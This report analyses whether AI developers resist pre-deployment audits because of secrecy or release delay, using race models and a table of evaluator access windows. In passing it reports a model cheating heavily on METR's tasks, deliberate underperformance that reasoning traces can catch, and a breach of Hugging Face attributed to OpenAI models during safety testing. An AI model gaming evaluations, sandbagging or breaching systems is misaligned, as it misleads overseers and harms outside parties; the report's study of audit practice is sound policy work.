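# Release Races and Resistance to Pre-Deployment AI Audits: Is the Obstacle Time or Secrecy?

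## Audits before launch and two explanations for resisting them

In a pre-deployment audit, people outside the company that built an AI model examine it before its release. This report concerns audits of frontier models, which are at or near the most capable level when released. Auditors mostly look for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for signs that a model acts in ways its makers did not intend. Other industries do similar testing, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys.

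AI companies often cut pre-deployment audits short, restrict them, or launch without them. One explanation is that an audit would expose trade secrets. Another is that an audit takes days, and a company racing for customers and a technical lead cares more about losing that time than about exposing secrets. Better protection for secrets would address the first concern but do little about the second.

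Outside bodies called evaluators carry out the audits, and two of the best known belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. METR and Apollo Research are independent organisations, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, but the payment never depends on the result, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*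 (2025).

Nearly all of this depends on the companies' consent. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Much of the testing before launches does not meet this definition.

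### What an evaluator needs to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator receives into access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access has three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts, usually through an interface to the company's own servers, and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its internal states.

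Even black-box access varies. The customer version of a model will refuse to discuss nerve agents, and a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or safety training is blocking it. Developers therefore sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, and let evaluators switch off the filters around the model. They may also share the raw reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its answer, which help testers catch a model that underperforms on purpose.

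Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. It takes time, and includes rewriting prompts, connecting the model to software tools, training it further and breaking its safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asks for a helpful-only version of the model, safeguards that testers can turn on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own testers, including about their internal results.

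METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows why a developer's documents matter to auditors as well as its model. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (saved version) of the model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning traces, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information,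 although METR says it changed no conclusion after the company's review.

### The weeks before a launch

Most launches follow roughly the same order, with internal safety tests beginning before training ends. Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 from several points in training, some with safety training and some without, and then tested the release candidate. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies. Nine of the policies set out when or how often to run tests, and nine named conditions under which the company would halt a release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

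Outside tests usually happen late, once a near-final version exists. UK AISI plans them in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, the institute adds manual attacks and some expert probing, which take another one to two weeks. The deepest tier can last several weeks and may include trials that compare people working with and without the model.

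The developer then fixes what the testers found and releases the model. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team (testers who simulate attacks), describes companies trying to repair a problem and reporting back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Outside testing is the easiest of these stages to shorten. It cannot fully start until the model is nearly done, and the developer usually wants to launch soon after that, so any delay in training cuts into the testers' time unless the launch date moves too. In most cases the developer can also launch without an outside test and break no rule. To save time, UK AISI writes its methods and drafts its reports before it receives a model, so that its tests can start at once. But testers told Axios that they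 often share a single interface whose usage caps stop them from running large tests in the days they have.

The access window is the number of days an evaluator actually has with a model before release. The review period is the number of days that a rule, agreement or proposal sets aside, such as the 20 business days that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations, or the 90 and 30 days at issue in the United States in 2026. The two can differ widely, and even the access window can overstate the time spent on evaluation. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen cautions that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation.

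Neither figure shows how long an audit delays a release. That depends on the audit's serial days, the days that cannot overlap with other work and so push back the release date. Suppose an audit needs 20 business days and the developer still has 15 business days of safety training and repairs to do. If the evaluator starts immediately on the current checkpoint, 15 days overlap and the launch slips by five. If the evaluator must wait for the finished model, the same audit delays the launch by 20 days.

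If evaluators start early, the model may change a good deal before release, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so they may end up testing something the public never gets. The Decoder reports that a former technical employee considered testing checkpoints bad practice, and that OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, but it regards how similar they must be to the final model as an open scientific question.

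Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, long before any customer sees it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports this argument because OpenAI's models carried it out during safety testing. Earlier tests could overlap with development and add little delay. A rule that made developers wait for an audit before using a model themselves would slow them far more, because they would lose the model's help in their own work.

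### Disclosure cost and delay cost

On the secrecy account, developers resist audits because of disclosure cost, which is what they expect to lose if an audit exposes confidential information. An evaluator who can read a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture. Leaked records of successful attacks on the safeguards would help criminals. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably contain these risks as companies in other industries do, with nondisclosure agreements, controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. But they are outside researchers, and resistance depends on what developers themselves expect to lose.

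The time explanation is that developers resist audits because of delay cost, which is what a developer loses when a release, or its own use of the model, comes later. The loss includes sales, customers who settle on a rival's product, and time at the technical frontier. Brundage and colleagues describe time pressure on internal testing, with safety teams pushed to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Fear of disclosure cannot explain this pressure, because those teams already know the secrets. However, Brundage and colleagues cite only one instance, and it concerns a company's own staff rather than outside auditors.

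Both explanations predict some resistance, so resistance alone does not show which one is right. They differ in what they predict would change a developer's behaviour.

| Situation | If disclosure cost drives resistance | If delay cost drives resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the bargaining | Who sees what, and where the information goes | How many days, and when they start |
| Stronger protection for secrets | Resistance softens | Little changes, unless the protection also saves days |
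| A longer review with the same access | Little changes | Resistance grows with each serial day |
| Deep access that holds up no launch | The developer still refuses or restricts it | The developer accepts it |
| Rivals must wait equally long | Little changes | Resistance softens |

The second row covers confidential verification tools, which let an outsider check a claim about a model without seeing the protected information behind it. If secrecy explains the resistance to audits, these tools should remove much of the objection.

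In practice, the two explanations overlap. Protecting confidential information takes staff time, so secrecy can cause delay, and giving evaluators more time gives them more chances to learn something confidential. The most informative cases are those in which either the delay or the risk of disclosure is close to zero.

In 2023, the British government asked the leading AI developers for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Handing over a copy need not have delayed any launch, so secrecy rather than time explains the companies' refusal. According to TIME, the two sides settled on testing through an interface, and the companies promised to keep no logs of the tests.

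METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to a product launch. The companies' cooperation fits the time explanation, which predicts that developers will mind deep access less when it doesn't delay them. But all four companies volunteered and several already knew METR, so the pilot is a weak test of that explanation.

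### Refusing, shortening and narrowing

A developer can resist an audit by refusing it before launch, shortening it by giving access for fewer days, or narrowing it by withholding some kinds of access or information. Each form of resistance gives different evidence about the developer's motive.

Refusal is the hardest response to interpret, because it avoids both delay and disclosure. In 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the UK institute before release, and that Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without giving the institute a window to test it. Others disputed Politico's account, which is hard to check because of secrecy about unreleased models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", which fits either explanation.

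Shortening an audit fits the time explanation better than the secrecy one. In February 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that the companies were urging the UK institute to hurry and wanted to know how long its tests would take. They also asked what would happen if it found a fault, which is a separate worry. A company may also want a short audit even when it isn't racing to release, because supervising outside testers takes up staff and it may have few people to spare.

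Narrowing an audit usually points to secrecy, as it did with the weights. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models and information that it intends to make public, and it grants deeper access when it judges that an evaluation needs it. Yet a developer may also narrow an audit because time is short, since evaluators with one week cannot read a thick file of internal documents. Charnock and colleagues suggest a trade that helps to separate the two motives. A company that is short of time can partly make up for it by giving evaluators richer information or deeper access, which lets them reach firmer results from fewer tests. A developer concerned mainly about time should accept that trade, so one that offers both few days and shallow access has some reason besides time.

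### Other motives

Developers may also resist audits because they fear that review will turn into licensing. UK AISI has tried to calm this fear by insisting that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, told its members that the institute is not a regulator. If this fear is the main reason for resistance, developers would probably accept a fairly long review that cannot stop a release but oppose a short one that can.

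Developers may also resist audits because they fear liability. If an evaluator warned a company in writing and the company released the model anyway, the warning would help anyone who sued after an accident. Brundage and colleagues argue the opposite, that a credible audit helps a company show it took reasonable care. A developer worried about liability should care most about who may publish or keep the findings. OpenAI's contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models, and any work an assessor produces with them, as confidential. This protects trade secrets but would also keep bad news private, so the clause alone may not show which motive is behind it.

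Developers may also doubt that the reviewer is competent. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations is not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that some experiments could be done only inside the companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on protocols or scope for outside assessments and notes that the expertise is concentrated in a handful of organisations. A developer that expects to learn nothing from a three-week review will be less willing to wait for it. Developers with this doubt will probably prefer some evaluators over others and argue about methods.

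Last, a company may dislike regulation itself. It might agree to a test voluntarily but oppose the same test as a legal requirement, even if the test exposed no secrets and didn't delay the launch. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico in 2024 that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. That sounds like a complaint about regulators, although a separate audit in each country would also take many days.

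## What economic models of a race predict

A developer may have several reasons to resist an audit, but it has to reach one decision. A simple rule shows how time and secrecy enter into it. The developer accepts an audit if

benefit of the audit > (daily delay cost × serial days) + (chance of a leak × loss from a leak)

The benefit is what the developer gains, such as finding faults before customers do, a stronger defence in court, or a better relationship with a government. Benefits to the public count only as far as the developer cares about them. The daily delay cost is the profit the developer loses for each day its release slips, and only serial days count. The chance of a leak is the chance the audit adds to the existing risk that a hacker or an employee gives the secrets away. The loss from a leak is the profit the developer would lose if rivals or criminals had the information.

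### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical developer's new model is 45 days ahead of its nearest rival, and each day of that lead brings $4 million in extra profit. An outside review takes 30 days and can't overlap with other release work, so the delay costs $120 million. The developer estimates a 1% chance that the review leaks its secrets and a $2 billion loss if it does, for an expected loss of $20 million. It will accept the review only if the benefit exceeds $140 million.

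A perfect confidential verification tool would remove the leak risk but not the $120 million delay cost. If only 5 of the 30 days were serial, the delay would cost $20 million, the same as the expected loss from a leak. The two costs are equal when the number of serial days equals the expected leak loss divided by the daily delay cost. If a developer put the chance of a leak higher, at 6%, the costs would be equal at 30 serial days.

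The larger cost does not always determine whether a developer accepts an audit. Suppose the developer values the audit at $130 million. It would refuse at a cost of $140 million but accept if a tool that protects secrets lowered the cost to $120 million, even though delay makes up six-sevenths of the original total. If it valued the audit at only $50 million, the tool would not change its decision, but cutting the serial days to five would, because the cost would fall to $40 million.

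Now suppose the rival must also wait 30 days. The developer keeps its 45-day lead, worth $180 million, but receives the money a month later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month for AI developers. At that rate, the delay costs the developer about $450,000.

| Invented case | Delay cost | Expected leak loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
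| 30 serial days, rival free to launch | $120 million | $20 million | $140 million |
| The same, with no leak risk | $120 million | 0 | $120 million |
| 5 serial days, rival free to launch | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 30 serial days, rival waits as long | about $0.5 million | $20 million | about $20.5 million |

If time drives the resistance, developers should therefore oppose a one-sided review much more strongly than a shared one. The last row also shows that once everyone has to wait, developers lose more from reduced secrecy than from delay, so a developer that still objects to a truly shared review probably has some reason other than protecting its lead.

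Few reviews apply to every competitor, however. A rule that binds only American companies delays all of them but none of their Chinese competitors. The effect also depends on how the rule counts the days. If each developer waits 30 days after submitting its model, the gap between them remains, but if the review ends on the same date for everyone, the leader loses its lead.

### What a month is worth in a race

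Gan's model quantifies the difference between one-sided and shared delay. Three labs race from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. The winner takes half of the industry's value at the end, and all three labs split the other half equally. A one-month head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

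By these figures, a one-month delay for only one lab reduces its expected gain by about 2.75%. Of that, 2.5 points come from a lower chance of winning the prize and 0.25 from being paid later. If all three labs wait, each loses only the 0.25%. Neither estimate includes any benefit from a safer pace.

In the worst case, a leak would make the lab lose its whole chance at the prize, which is half of what it stands to gain. A 1% risk of such a leak is therefore an expected loss of 0.5% of what it stands to gain, which is more than the loss from a shared month of delay and much less than the loss from a one-sided month. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would put half their computing power into capability research, as the scenario assumes, rather than estimating it from company data. The 11-to-1 ratio therefore illustrates the mechanism but cannot show how large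 the effect is in the real industry.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Because the accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, the labs in the model race exactly as before. The companies' willingness to sign fits the time explanation, because an audit that delays nothing does not shrink a company's lead. But the accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to publish audit results, so a company worried about secrets would also have little reason not to sign.

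### How a race wears down precautions

Competing developers may cut precautions that all of them would prefer to keep. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

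A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing. If its enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that one team trims its safety slightly. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to the cut divided by the maximum capability, and each extra win is worth its safety level times its enmity. Against this, it runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

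safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × n)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. At that level no team gains by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams or more enmity mean less safety.

The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. It can take full precautions if the lead is big, but if the lead is small it must cut them until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1.

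| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams does not always raise the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety. If capability also matters much more than skimping for winning the race, adding teams lowers the risk by making a weak winner less likely. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

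An audit that adds days to the release schedule resembles the safety choice in this model, since it lowers a developer's score in the race. The model implies that such an audit hurts a developer most when the leading developers are close together. It also points to a possible problem for evaluators, because rivals can use published findings about an AI model's abilities to judge how close they are.

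*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because the two companies in its model can respond to each other over time. Each company chooses how fast to develop at every moment, from a full pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible whenever the more capable company gets ahead of that research. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

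The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. At low risk, the companies race. At high risk, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can keep to the pace of safety research. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and a company that expects its rival to race will race too. In one numerical example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it also keeps racing. Both companies would be better off under mutual restraint, but the leader cannot bring it about by slowing down alone.

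Restraint in the middle range also depends on what each company can see. If a company's internal models stay hidden until deployment, it can cheat and build a lead before its rival reacts, and restraint survives only if that delay is short enough. An evaluator who reported on internal models could shorten the delay. Companies that release a new model every few months and watch one another closely are probably nearer to this setting than to a contest with one winner. This weakens the case against publishing findings but doesn't remove it, since a company that learns it is only just ahead may still rush its next launch.

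### The number of rivals

In Gan's model, labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The loss to a lab that delays alone for a month hardly changes, at roughly 2.5% of its stake with two labs and 2.7% with four. But with more labs, each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates, so it gains less from slowing down. In terms of the decision rule, extra rivals mainly lower the benefit that a developer sees in an audit.

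Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding companies to the race shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Gan finds, however, that individual labs may slow down as the field grows if each new lab brings its own danger rather than dividing a fixed total. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

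### Leaders and followers

A review that binds only the leader shortens its lead and can reverse it. The hypothetical developer with a 45-day lead would still launch 15 days ahead after a 30-day review, but if its lead were 10 days, the same review would put it 20 days behind. Its rival would gain in both cases. A review that binds both developers preserves their order, which suits the leader but doesn't help the follower catch up. Followers therefore have some reason to prefer rules that bind only the most capable models, and leaders have some reason to want rules that bind everyone.

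In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine which competitor is more likely to cut corners. They model states competing for a decisive advantage, so the results apply to companies only by analogy. Each state starts with a level of knowledge that may rise each round. It can wait, deploy a cautious version of the technology, or deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

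A follower that is far behind tends not to gamble, because it would probably lose anyway. A follower that is fairly close gambles if it badly wants to avoid losing, and in that situation the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race, in which the runner tempted to take a shortcut is the one slightly behind the leaders. If rivalry is mild, a clear gap is safer than a tie.

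They also find that making a technology safer can increase total risk. In an example with mild rivalry, the states always deploy the most powerful version when its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both prefer a more cautious version or waiting. Lowering that chance from 21% to 16% would therefore encourage them to deploy the most powerful version. An audit could have the same effect if it led to repairs that made a developer comfortable releasing a model it would otherwise have held back.

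Some behavioural evidence supports the point about followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. They had much less at stake than a company does, but the experiment at least shows that this tendency to act less safely when behind does not depend on the perfectly calculating players that the formal models assume.

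### When waiting can hold

If every developer would rather wait than race, but none will wait alone, they have a collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list the conditions that help companies solve it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other, when they share large gains from cooperating and large losses from failing to, when a company that cooperates loses little if others cheat, and when it would gain little by cheating.

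A developer that accepts an audit while a competitor skips it is delayed when its competitor is not. Trust can reduce the fear of this loss, but a law that makes all competitors wait can remove most of the loss itself, and if the law is enforced, companies need not trust each other's promises. This gives a company a selfish reason to support regulation, a point Bueno de Mesquita also makes in the University of Chicago's account. A developer could therefore consistently oppose a voluntary audit and support a compulsory one.

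The models differ on how rivals would respond to one company's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one company credibly commits to a safer pace. In Gan's main case, when one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would come from applying the same limit to all three labs. Gan also finds that small acts of restraint can make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway.

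In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If companies can't reliably observe one another, each holds out, hoping the others will give in first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers who fear coming second undervalue the option to wait, whereas ordinary models of research treat a safety test as a temporary delay.

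### Models of the waiting period itself

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models the launch date directly. Two companies improve their models over time and choose when to release them, and whoever launches first takes more than half of the market. Both launch too early from society's point of view. A minimum quality standard can correct this, because neither company gains by being ready first with a model it isn't allowed to sell.

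Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period does the reverse. Companies must freeze a model when they submit it for review, so they submit earlier to protect their place in the queue. If the review takes one month, a company that would have launched in month 12 submits in month 11. It still launches in month 12, but with a model that has had one month less work.

There are two reasons to doubt this result. First, Qi's model assumes that an AI model's quality depends only on how long the company worked on it before submission. The review therefore cannot find or repair anything, and the waiting period has no benefit by assumption. Second, the result seems to conflict with Qi's own payoffs. An equal wait for both companies reduces the value of every possible launch date by the same percentage, so the best date to submit should not change. The companies would then submit in month 12 and launch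 in month 13, and their only loss would come from the postponement, as in the shared case of the worked example. Still, the assumption about freezing matters in practice, because fewer of the days are serial if a developer may keep improving its model during the review.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a different use of the waiting time. A lab gives a new model only to defenders of computer systems, who use it to find and patch security flaws, and chooses how many weeks to wait before releasing it to everyone else. The lab weighs the defenders' gain against a delay cost that grows in proportion to the wait, as in the decision rule. As the weekly cost rises, the best waiting period shrinks in steps.

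The model's recommended delay for the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview is about 24 weeks, assuming each week of delay costs the lab one-twentieth of the damage that attackers do in a week by exploiting one unpatched flaw. The modeled lab has no competitors and treats the defenders' losses as its own, so a company in a race would probably choose a much shorter delay.

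### How large is the delay cost?

Landolt and colleagues say that the cost of delay varies by lab and release and is not directly observable, so they try a range of values. Gan and Qi also assume their figures. None of the three models compares the cost of a delay with the cost of a leak to an auditor. They show why a developer in a race would dislike audit days that delay release, but not that it dislikes them more than it fears exposure.

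The cost of a day's delay depends heavily on how easily customers switch. If they switch easily, a late developer loses sales only during the delay and wins customers back once it launches. If they rarely switch, a customer who signs with a rival during the delay may stay for years, so each day costs far more than a day's profit. Falling prices also make delay more costly. A developer can charge extra for a new ability only until rivals offer it more cheaply, and a 30-day delay may use up most of that period.

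Askell and colleagues point out that being late can even be an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want, and work under clearer regulation. They cite studies arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and say their own analysis applies only where going first brings at least a moderate advantage. Where it doesn't, the daily cost of delay may be close to zero, and resistance to audits would need another explanation.

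A developer's research also slows if it is not allowed to use the model internally while it waits. In Gan's model, this is the only way a review sets a developer back, because sales to customers do not affect who wins the prize. Gan assumes that the strongest models speed up research tenfold over the course of the race, for the same computing power.

A complete halt in capability research gives an upper limit on this delay. Under Gan's equations, a one-month halt at the start of the 18-month race delays the finish by only about 0.36 months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab later makes up the work faster. A halt in the last month delays the finish by about 0.95 months. A ban on internal use would cause a shorter delay than either, since the lab could keep using its previous model, but the delay would grow as models take over more of the research.

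### When an accident costs more than a delay

A developer that launches too soon may lose more than it would by waiting. Askell and colleagues list reputational damage, lawsuits and burdensome regulation among the possible losses. In the decision rule, avoiding these losses is part of the benefit of an audit. If a serious accident would cost the hypothetical developer $10 billion, the 30-day review would pay for itself by lowering the chance of an accident by 1.4 percentage points. With only five serial days, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough.

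Whether developers see it this way depends on how much of the damage they expect to bear. Customers can rarely judge how safe a model is, so they may not reward a company for a careful launch. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, which limits how much it will worry about the worst outcomes. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys the prospects of all three labs, yet each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

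Askell and colleagues think that drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Stricter liability for AI developers would similarly raise the benefit of an audit without making it quicker or more private.

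## Records of how long evaluators had

The economic models assume a price for each day of delay because outsiders cannot observe it. For some releases, though, outsiders can learn how many days evaluators had from the evaluators' reports and from system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe its safety tests. A short window both saves time and limits what an evaluator can learn, so it does not by itself explain why a developer resists audits. It also helps to know what else the developer shared in those days, and whether evaluators got more time when no launch was pending.

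### Access windows from 2023 to 2026

miclchen has collected the windows that developers and evaluators made public, up to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The table below draws on that list and adds GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Each row gives the window of one evaluator or group, and other testers of the same model may have had more or less time. SecureBio, in the row for GPT-5.5, is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

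| Model and release | Evaluator | Access window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Length not stated; recruiting began about 7 months before launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week of work |
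| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks, with 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
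| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June and July 2026 | Four private red-team organisations | 23 days before the limited preview, 36 before general release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June and July 2026 | METR | Not stated by METR or OpenAI |

METR's own publications support two of these entries. METR received a GPT-4.5 checkpoint a week before release, and its GPT-5 report says it had access four weeks before launch. For o3, OpenAI's system card lists 15 days of work by METR, but METR wrote that it had "only three weeks", which may include time it spent on analysis after its tests ended.

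The entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less certain. METR did most of that work in a single week, but it published the report on 4 April 2025, more than a month after the model's release, so the week may have come after the release too. The GPT-4 entry has no access period. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but nobody has published how long each of them had the model.

Evaluators' access windows have lengthened as well as shortened. METR had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, at least 15 with o3, about four weeks with GPT-5 and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from about seven days to eight and then to three working days between September 2025 and February 2026. The big drop in the table, between GPT-4o and o1-preview, is not a like-for-like comparison, because the first two rows cover whole testing programmes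 and the later ones cover a single evaluator's access.

Nearly all the later windows are shorter than evaluators and regulators recommend. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, and the European Union's Code of Practice has the same figure. Only two windows since September 2024 are that long. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before launch but spent about 15 of them testing. The four private organisations that attacked GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had about 25 business days before the general release.

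### What the table leaves out

miclchen assembled the list with research by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it, and asks readers who need verified figures to go to the original documents. It covers only models with a stated or approximate duration. Many others had outside testing of unknown length, and Claude Mythos Preview has no entry. Developers who gave unusually little time may be less inclined to publish the number, in which case the typical window is shorter than the table suggests.

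The figures also come from interested parties. A developer writes its own system card, evaluators often need the developer's approval before they publish anything, and nobody audits the dates. The gap between the two sides' figures for o3, 15 days and three weeks, suggests how imprecise these counts can be.

A table of access windows also leaves out refusals. In September 2026, reports emerged that UK AISI would not get access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In such a case the institute gets zero days, but the table treats the window as missing, so an average taken from it would overstate the time that evaluators get.

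The amount of testing done in a day of access can also vary widely. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, so perhaps half of the week or less was spent attacking the model. Usage caps also limit testing. If an evaluation needs 20,000 test runs and a shared interface allows the evaluator 2,000 a day, the runs take ten days however many people the evaluator employs. Doubling the cap would reduce that to five days.

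Neither secrecy nor time pressure explains the caps well. They do little to protect secrets, since evaluators see the same kind of answers with or without them. A developer that cared only about its launch date would raise them so that evaluators finished sooner. Low caps do save computing power, which a developer can sell to customers or use in research. Evaluators' apparent lack of time may come partly from a shortage of chips, or of staff with time to set up a better interface.

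### Press reports of shrinking windows

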